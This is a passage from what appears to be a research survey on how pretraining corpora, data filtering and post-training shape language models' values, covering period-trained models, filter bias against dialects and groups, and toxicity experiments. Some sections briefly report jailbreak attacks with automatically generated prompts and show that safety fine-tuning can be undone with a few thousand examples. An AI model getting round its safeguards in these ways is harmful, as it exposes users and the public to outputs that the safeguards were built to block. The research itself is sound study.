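Text from another period offers a stronger contrast, because moral views have changed so much. Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" models in *Introducing talkie*, and credit the term to Owain Evans. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model about half that size on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of that text came from books in Harvard's library, so its sampling frame resembles that of the Brown Corpus, which drew on libraries in Providence.

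The plainest example of period values comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers gave two of them the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia" to continue. The smaller one produced an antisemitic stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one wrote in the style of a demographic study and invented the statistics, counting 700,000 foreign Jews in a province where it had put the total at 82,000 a few lines earlier. When the researchers gave the larger model a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", it wrote a birth notice.

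A model trained on no later text can only have learned its prejudice about the tavern-keeper from its corpus, so this is clear even without a control group. The birth notice shows how much the output depends on the prompt, and the heading all but instructed the model to write an antisemitic column. One sample of each kind can't show how often the models would express such views unprompted.

A model can also absorb attitudes as associations between words. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), the word "progress" is close to "empire", "conquest" and "missionary" in a model of Victorian text, and close to "improvement" and "machine" in a modern one. This suggests that the first model absorbed Victorian attitudes, but a historian of the British Empire might make the same associations without sharing those attitudes.

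A period model represents the people who got into print. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an article in the history newsletter Res Obscura, describes asking 70 separate runs of talkie about their age, profession and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of the texts may not model the minds that wrote them.

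Modern text also leaks into historical corpora. Luo and colleagues found that their 1913 model knew about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a periodical catalogued under the year it began, so decades of later volumes passed the date filter. Leaked facts are easy to catch by asking about 1964, but they point out that leaked values are harder to catch because someone has to draw them out and then judge whether a person in 1913 could have held them.

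Post-training is another source of a model's values. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, its developers trained the chat version on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, then refined it with a language model as judge. Luo and colleagues warn that such feedback carries modern habits into a period model. They restricted the answers in their own fine-tuning data to words from the historical passage each answer was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

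Two sources come close to a proper survey of a period model's morals. For *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), researchers asked talkie 12 moral questions from long-running opinion polls to produce material for a guessing game. They kept only answers that were coherent, brief and possible for a participant to guess, so the answers can't show how often the model takes each side. Talkie's developers have also released a twin, a base model with the same architecture and training computation, for comparing period models with modern ones. If someone gave both base models a full values survey, the differences in their answers would be about the best causal evidence available on how a whole corpus affects a model's values.

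Asking a modern model to play a historical character is a poor substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that leading models were unconvincing when prompted to write as people of the past, and cites evidence that traces of modern pretraining remain even after fine-tuning on old text.

### Documents about animals

Changing the period a corpus comes from changes everything in it at once. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to add a single value, compassion for animals, which is easier to isolate because developers have seldom trained for it.

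Brazilek and Tidmarsh had a language model write roughly 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports and policy papers, in which concern for animal welfare accompanies competent work and good results. None of the documents contained an instruction to care about animals. Their template included the claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other creatures, and software varied details such as the institution, subject and document type. For comparison, they prepared a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gives compassionate answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through post-training, on each set.

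The test had 26 questions about situations such as farming, wildlife management and encounters with unfamiliar species. Another language model judged whether each answer met criteria such as acknowledging that animals can feel pain. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%.

That isn't a fair comparison of formats. The documents were much longer, and training on dialogues counts only the assistant's words, so the copy trained on documents learned from 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million, against 0.19 million for the other copy). Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this. The judge was also a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote the documents, so it may favour answers that resemble its own writing. In another of their experiments, documents by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, while documents that two rival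 models wrote from the same templates led to 37.3% and 38.4%.

Next they trained both copies on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Further training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the documents' advantage had disappeared. It is less clear how much compassion was lost, because the table has no row for a copy that learned nothing about animals. The second copy's score rose by 11 points during training on unrelated material, which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions in general.

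A separate experiment did have a suitable control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on the animal test, and the control scored 44.8%. The animal-trained model was also more compassionate towards people, whom its documents never mentioned, and that difference was still significant after further instruction tuning. This result gives some support to the paper's claim of robustness to later fine-tuning, though the main comparison counts against it.

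The controlled experiment is causal evidence that a few million tokens can teach a small model a value, and that the model can apply the value to cases outside the text. The value may not last, however. Tice and colleagues found more lasting effects from text about AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues added their documents before any post-training.

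### How much survives post-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why fine-tuning wears off. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and compare the datasets to springs in a row, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. When further training pulls on the model, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

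|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂,

where |D| is the amount of data and Δ is the change in how far the model's output is from it. Suppose a model had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 40 billion of post-training, a ratio of 200 to 1. By this rule, a small amount of further training would disturb its fit to the post-training data about 200 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation assumes the model fits all its data at once, but real training happens in order, and the latest text tends to have the most influence. The rule is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

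Ji and colleagues saved successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers was easier in every case, which they call resistance. In one comparison the loss was 0.159, against 0.202 in the other direction. But a later version has already passed through the earlier one's state, which may be enough to explain why it learns those answers more easily.

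The other test was for what they call rebound. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The drop was steeper in larger models, and in versions of one model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

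This is causal evidence that fine-tuning is easy to undo, and that more pretraining makes it easier. It is weaker evidence that the models were returning to their pretraining. The new examples were unsafe or negative, so a model that was only learning from them would have changed in the same way. Training on unrelated data, as the animal study did, would be a better test. Ji and colleagues measured safety and sentiment, and views on abortion or religion may not behave the same way.

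Their rule might explain why the effect of the animal documents faded. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents looked like pretraining text, but 5 million tokens added at the end is a tiny dataset by pretraining standards, and the rule predicts that a model loses its fit to small datasets first. We can therefore learn little from this result about values that appear throughout trillions of tokens from the start.

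There is also good evidence that post-training changes a model's opinions. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning shifted the average position in each model family and narrowed the spread of answers. It moved the Qwen models closer to human averages and the early Llama models well away from them. Each pair shares a pretraining corpus, so post-training caused these shifts, although the comparison can't show which part of post-training was responsible. Zhang and colleagues also say that instruction tuning fails to overwrite a model's underlying preferences, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

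Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed some values more easily than others. By their measure, it shifted "power" by 0.835 in a small Qwen model but "tradition" by only 0.227, and they classed tradition in that model as a value to change in pretraining. They suspect that pretraining text and human feedback together push models towards positive-sounding values, but they didn't test this by varying the text.

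The two sets of findings are compatible, because post-training can determine what opinion a model gives when asked, while pretraining still affects how easily later training changes it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by contrast, even the scores on values depended mainly on pretraining. Developers who publish a model's weights have the most reason to worry about later training, because anyone can then do it. Ji and colleagues undid much of their own training with no more than 2,000 examples.

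## Whose writing the filters remove

A text can affect a model's values only if it gets into the training data, and most crawled text does not. Google researchers built C4, for years one of the most popular training corpora, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens of English and the finished corpus 156 billion, so cleaning discarded about 89% of the text. Filtering is in effect a second round of sampling, and it is no more random than the crawl.

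### How the filters work

The crudest filter is a word list. C4's builders deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list removed about 8% of the pages that had passed C4's other filters, but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

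A toxicity classifier takes more account of context. People label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, and a small model learns to predict their labels. The model then estimates the probability that each new text is toxic, and the developer removes any text that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8. The result depends heavily on which classifier the developer picks. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran three classifiers on the same web text. Google's Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier used for one of the earlier Olmo corpora flagged 2,649. Profanity-check agreed with only 35.8% of the Olmo classifier's choices.

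Quality classifiers usually remove far more. The developer picks a reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia, and trains a classifier to tell its documents from random web pages. The classifier scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, often the top 10%. For GPT-3, the reference set was a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For some newer filters, such as FineWeb-Edu's, a language model rates sample pages for a property like educational value, and the developer trains the classifier on those ratings.

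### What a quality filter samples

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would assign to a page x:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of such a page in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability on the web. Suppose biographies make up 20% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while personal diaries make up 1% of the reference set and 5% of the web. If the classifier can tell only what kind of page it has, every biography scores 0.2/0.21, or 0.95, and every diary scores 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. With a cut-off at 0.5, all the biographies stay and all the diaries go, however well written they are.

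Diaries now have no chance of selection, though the developer may still describe the result as a sample of the English web. Cheap thrillers were left out of the Brown Corpus in the same way, because its books were sampled from two Providence libraries and neither had bought them. The reference set has become the target population, although the developer may have chosen it only as a rough example of decent prose.

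The score also falls when a page resembles the rest of the web, so the replacement isn't exact. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly selective samples. Test results generally improved, but with most reference sets the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. A strict filter selects for the part of the reference set that is least like ordinary web pages, so it samples an even narrower population.

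Reference sets draw heavily on particular groups of writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined an open copy of GPT-3's Reddit-based collection, which includes a page if a post linking to it got at least three upvotes. In that copy, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news sites dominate. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. Wikipedia has long had a shortage of women editors. Of the ten people its English edition mentions most often, seven are American presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and the only woman is a British monarch.

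Current filters work the same way but use different reference texts. DCLM's filter, one of the most widely used, relies on text from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and on a collection of instructions and answers that language models wrote. Part of its reference text is therefore chatbot prose, so the filter probably favors web pages that chatbots wrote.

The scores also depend on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting poor text in the style of Wikipedia could lift it over a filter's threshold. Results also depend on the random sample used to train the classifier. In a French experiment reported in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), changing that sample affected the final model's results more than changing the random seed for the model's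 own training.

### School newspapers

GPT-3's filter is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the filter whose social effects researchers have studied most closely. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for this because they are all roughly the same kind of writing, and each school's address links it to census data.

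Papers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees went with one extra point of average quality score, as did a doubling of house prices. These modest effects add up. The regression predicts that a school in a wholly urban area, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, will score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural area, where the figures are 20% and $100,000. Location accounts for 6.9 points of that gap, education for 2.4 and house prices for 3.0. Even so, the social variables explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

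Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. People often write in the first person when they explain what they did and whether they regret it, so a filter that marks down the first person also marks down writing that a developer concerned with conduct might want to keep.

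The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as high as those from reliable ones. Scores for essays from an English exam for foreign students depended far more on the topic than on the grade, and essays about advertising scored higher than all the others by a wide margin. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored below fan fiction.

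### Sopranos and home inspectors

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used more direct evidence about individual authors than a postcode provides. The researchers collected 10.3 million pages on which website owners describe themselves, extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location, and paired each description with another page from the same site. They then ran ten filters on those other pages, some for quality and some for whether the text was English.

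One study compared the filters by having each remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A filter unrelated to occupation would remove about 10% of every profession's pages. The study's copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. When only the highest-scoring tenth was kept, 38% of the pages by news correspondents remained. When Wikipedia was the only reference text, the most favoured occupations included soprano, conductor and composer. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

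Most of this comes from subject matter. Wikipedia covers opera at length but says very little about damp basements, so a classifier trained on it in effect sorts pages by topic. Nearly all the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay editors. Companies' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

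The language filters had a geographical bias. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because pages from Asia more often include a second language and partly because the filter misclassified names of people, places and products as foreign text. The gap between Asia and other continents remained after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. They found no significant link between removal rates and a country's wealth.

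### African American Language

The study of C4 by Dodge and colleagues is the best-known evidence against word lists. They estimated each document's dialect from its wording, using a classifier built from tweets and American census data. C4's word list removed 42% of the documents that the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English.

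Much of what the list removed wasn't obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the documents, and others concerned medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled documents were therefore what the list was meant to catch, but Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists at all.

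*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 12 open corpora. It uses the term African American Language for a variety with its own grammar that many but not all African Americans speak. For example, the habitual "be" in "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. The same classifier assigned 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, to this variety, compared with 0.07% in C4 and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which was included as a baseline. African Americans are about 13% of the American population.

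By their count, C4 contains 280,604 such documents, and the version without the word list contains 447,032. The list therefore removed 37% of them, a little less than Dodge and colleagues had found. Without it, the share would have been 0.11%, so most of the shortage must come from other causes, such as what people post in public, what the crawler reaches, and C4's other filters. One of those filters removed any page that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English.

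All these figures depend on the dialect classifier, which is poor at recognising African American Language in web pages. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts and found features of the dialect in 45% of those that the classifier had rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported was therefore probably not in the dialect. The classifier may also have missed documents that were.

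The texts that did contain the dialect often represented its speakers badly. The readers judged 51% of those in C4 unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The readers also judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. These last two figures are unreliable, because the readers hardly agreed about which texts deserved either label. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 that wasn't filtered with the word list, so the list did remove some of the text it was meant to.

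Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters on web text in African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language, and two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference. Yet most filters scored transcripts of everyday African American speech above tweets and hip-hop lyrics. The filters would therefore let through more of these transcripts, but few are online for a crawler to find.

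### Women in the text and women as authors

Filters don't all skew the data in the same direction. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, then tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each of about 103,000 English documents. They searched the documents for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia that records each person's sex and origin. They found an average of about 128,000 mentions per sample and sorted them into Western men, Western women, and men and women of what they call post-colonial origin, a group that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries.

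Before filtering, a sample had 22,185 mentions of Western women and 5,292 of post-colonial women, 21.5% of the total. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 3% of those of post-colonial women, which leaves about 26,390. It removed 2.3% and 1.6% for the two groups of men, which leaves about 98,340. The women's share is then 26,390/124,730, or 21.2%. The same calculation for the two quality classifiers gives the opposite result:

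| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions and changed the women's share by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

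The word lists and toxicity classifiers affected women most, but both quality classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier summarise their results by saying that filtering affects women most, setting aside the quality classifiers because they don't reliably remove harmful text. That is a fair reason in a study of harm reduction, but the quality classifiers affect the make-up of the corpus more because they remove so much. If a developer applied both the word list and the Reddit-based classifier, and the two acted independently, women's share would be about 24.4%.

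Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. Some developers would consider removing those mentions a success. Word lists also flag harmless text by mistake. The most frequent match for C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's first name, and the second most frequent match for a list of hate terms was "married to".

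The quality classifiers were worse at removing harmful text than random deletion would have been. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of the sentences that mentioned someone, but 90.5% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful (the paper also gives this figure as 93.5%). The Reddit-based classifier kept 55% of all the sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones, which made harmful sentences about a quarter more common among those it kept.

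None of these percentages measures how much women write. They count the people a text mentions, so a woman's blog about the men's World Cup adds hundreds of mentions of men. They also count only names in Wikidata, which leaves out almost everyone who isn't notable. The self-descriptions that Lucy and colleagues collected are better evidence about authors. Their Wikipedia-based classifier favoured people who described themselves as sopranos, but it gave some of its lowest scores to the pages of people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama". A filter could therefore raise the share of famous women in a corpus while removing much of what mothers write about their own lives.

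A model learns about women from text that mentions them, but it learns to reproduce the habits of speech and judgement of the people who wrote the text. Whether a balanced corpus would reduce stereotyping, as Grieve and colleagues hope, therefore depends on who wrote the text.

### Why developers filter anyway

A developer can't leave the crawl unfiltered. Gururangan and colleagues, who criticize quality filters, note that much of the web is privacy policies copied from site to site, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. An unfiltered corpus would represent the output of spam programs more faithfully than the writing of any human community. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text on a large scale, and less so for picking out a small "golden" set.

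Filtering improves scores on standard tests, but the gains shrink in larger models. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the top-scoring 10% of pages with models trained on text cleaned only with simple rules. In models with 1 billion parameters, filtering raised the average score over nine tests from 38.5% to 41.4%. In models with 8 billion parameters, with filtering applied only to the last part of training, the better of the paper's two classifiers raised it from 52.9% to 53.4%.

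Strict filters may not be necessary for the largest models. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggest that a sufficiently large model can benefit from all of Common Crawl if it trains for long enough. The paper found little text there that outright harms a model's abilities. If that holds up, developers could keep the home inspectors' writing without lowering test scores much. They would still have to decide what to do about abusive text, because the same text can make a model both more capable and worse behaved.

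### A threshold for each group

One repair is to apply the quality filter separately within each stratum. Suppose 2% of a crawl is in some dialect, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring 10% of all pages. If only 2% of the dialect's pages score that high, the dialect falls to 0.4% of the corpus (0.02 × 0.02 / 0.10). If the developer instead keeps the top 10% of the dialect's pages and the top 10% of the rest, the dialect stays at 2%.

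Sabolčec and colleagues machine-translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the top-scoring 10% within each language. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text scored 61.6% on a test of cultural knowledge, against 61.4% for one whose filter did not rely on English classifiers.

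Separate thresholds protect a group's share of the corpus, but not the variety of writing within the group. The filter still ranks Basque pages by an English idea of educational value, so it may keep encyclopedia articles and remove pages written by cooks. Keeping a fixed 10% also ignores differences in quality between languages. If one language's pages are mostly spam and another's mostly newspapers, the developer keeps some of the spam and discards most of the newspapers.

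The method also requires knowing which stratum a page belongs to, but the dialect classifier was wrong about most of the C4 texts that native speakers checked. An author's class and region are even harder to determine, because most pages don't state them. Gururangan and colleagues point out that collecting such information on a large scale would amount to surveillance.

Their own proposals rely less on automatic sorting. They suggest seeking out text by people who are underrepresented in the usual sources, adding more genres, examining what each filter removes, and giving up the idea of a general-purpose corpus. Dodge and colleagues published the text of C4 from before and after filtering, which lets others examine what its filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide human reviewers rather than to delete text automatically.

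Deas and colleagues want speakers of African American Language to help choose the sources. That seems better than giving extra weight to the text already in the corpora, half of which may be imitation. They also warn that collecting more text without a community's consent threatens its privacy. They cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a dialect without speaking it. Choosing suitable texts would take more than a handful of advisers, because even three native speakers with similar training couldn't agree on which texts were stereotypes.

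## What happens when toxic or dangerous text is removed

Many developers filter pretraining text for harmful content as well as for quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and sensitive personal data among the material that Beam's developers removed from its corpus. Filters like these can aim to change a model's dispositions or to limit its knowledge. Developers delete racist abuse to make a model less inclined to write it, and they delete papers on dangerous pathogens so that the model couldn't help an attacker even if it were inclined to. In experiments so far, filtering has been much better at limiting knowledge than at changing dispositions.

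### Less toxic output and worse recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the standard early experiments on disposition, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on corpora that differed in age, sources and filtering. They filtered out toxic text using Google's Perspective classifier, with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3.

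The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text. They were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples. The strictest filter, which removed 39% of C4, also lowered average question-answering results by 2.7%.

Having less text may explain some of that loss, but it can't explain all of it, because question answering improved by 1.7% when the researchers removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents instead. Inverse filters like this one also produced the best recognition of toxicity on every dataset they tried.

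Books may be part of the reason. In the Pile, a public corpus with 22 sources, the books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also scored high for quality. Leaving them out reduced toxic output but made the models worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions. A filter that removes novels because of their language also removes a lot of good prose about how people treat each other.

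A more recent experiment, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), controlled better for size. It used the small, child-sized corpus from the BabyLM competition, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance as much but reduced bias less. So toxic text makes a base model more biased, at least at this scale.

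Few people use a base model directly, though. Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers prioritise recognising toxicity, since methods applied later could reduce toxic output. They didn't test whether those methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text.

### A toy model of a rare concept

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that a model that has seen very little toxic text has no clear internal concept of toxicity, which would make toxicity hard to suppress without damaging something else.

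As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Features of the text, such as being in French or being rude, tend to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. When a model has more features than numbers to represent them with, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

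Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If rudeness and slang overlapped by 0.8, pushing the model one step away from rudeness would also push it 0.8 of a step away from slang.

Li and colleagues first examined this in a tiny model that had only four numbers to represent 12 features, each a repeating sequence of symbols. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than about 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. They then made some sequences rarer than the rest. The rare sequences were more entangled than the others, but became less so as they added more examples.

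By analogy, a model trained on carefully cleaned text might represent toxicity along almost the same direction as something harmless. The analogy is loose, because the sequences had no meaning and toxicity is a much vaguer category than a string of symbols. The toy model mainly provided a hypothesis to test on real text.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, but kept the amount of C4 constant so that every model had the same amount of clean text. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

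Adding 4chan data had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU's exam questions ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would give 25%, so none of these models did much better than chance.

Li and colleagues used linear probes to look for a concept of toxicity inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers instead of its output. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and labels the text toxic if the total is above a cut-off. Since a probe can do so little by itself, high accuracy suggests that the model has already separated toxic text from harmless text.

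OLMo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that gather information from earlier words. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head to detect toxicity, using about 7,200 texts that people had rated for it, and tested the probes on about 1,800 more. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. The more useful difference was that the 4chan model had more heads with especially accurate probes.

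Li and colleagues' main method for reducing toxicity, called steering, acts on the best 30 of those heads. While the model writes, steering shifts the numbers in each head away from toxicity, along the direction that head's probe found. The table compares the model trained without 4chan with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for what the models wrote in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities. The loss is for ordinary web text, so a rise means a treatment has damaged the model.

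| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

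Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with every treatment it was less toxic. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 16.3 with almost no increase in loss, while the clean model reached 19.8 only with strong steering and a much higher loss. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the clean model.

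The figure of 2.6 is the most striking but the least useful, because steering made the model much worse at writing anything. At a loss of 3.23, it gives the correct next token only about half the probability it gave before steering. The result for preference tuning seems more important to me, because developers use this method routinely and it had little downside here. The gain from supervised fine-tuning was small.

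Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. Strong steering cut this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, the difference between the two steered models could be due to chance.

### How far the 4chan result reaches

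The experiment was limited in scale and scope. The models had about 1 billion parameters and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than 1% of Olmo 3's training tokens. Li and colleagues studied only one kind of harm, offensive language, and a model that never uses a slur may still flatter, lie or help with fraud. They also tried only a few kinds of post-training, without the long reinforcement learning that developers now use.

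The best share of toxic text may also be very different in a larger corpus. At 10%, the model had read about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan, which would be about 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A lightly filtered web crawl probably has enough toxic text already if a model needs a certain *number* of examples to form the concept, but a developer would have to add more on purpose if the model needs a certain *share*. Li and colleagues varied number and share together, so their results don't show which one matters, and they advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

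Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with raw abuse in a much larger model. In the nearest test, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text as in the original experiment. They trained one model only on text that a classifier had rated safe. For the others, they added material made from harmful pages, such as versions rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusing a harmful request. They introduced this material at the start of training, or after 20% or 60% of it.

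Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt under ordinary sampling. This fits the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to avoid harm. However, the other models' training also included examples of refusal, and most of the harmful material in it had been rewritten. The result is therefore evidence against simply leaving harmful material out, but it doesn't show that training on raw abuse helps.

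In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a single kind of text just before post-training. One copy trained on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Another trained on prose about values and about how AI models should behave.

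After identical fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Lu and colleagues then gave them all the same preference tuning on general-purpose data, which made them refuse less. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in a copy trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on the unsafe drafts and critiques. Training on the prose about values did little or nothing to limit the drop.

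A model may learn more from bad answers and critiques explaining why they are bad than from general statements of principle. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bad answers from that of the critiques. The protection also depended on training the model on that text last, and almost disappeared when the text was a tiny fraction of its training data.

### Removing a topic

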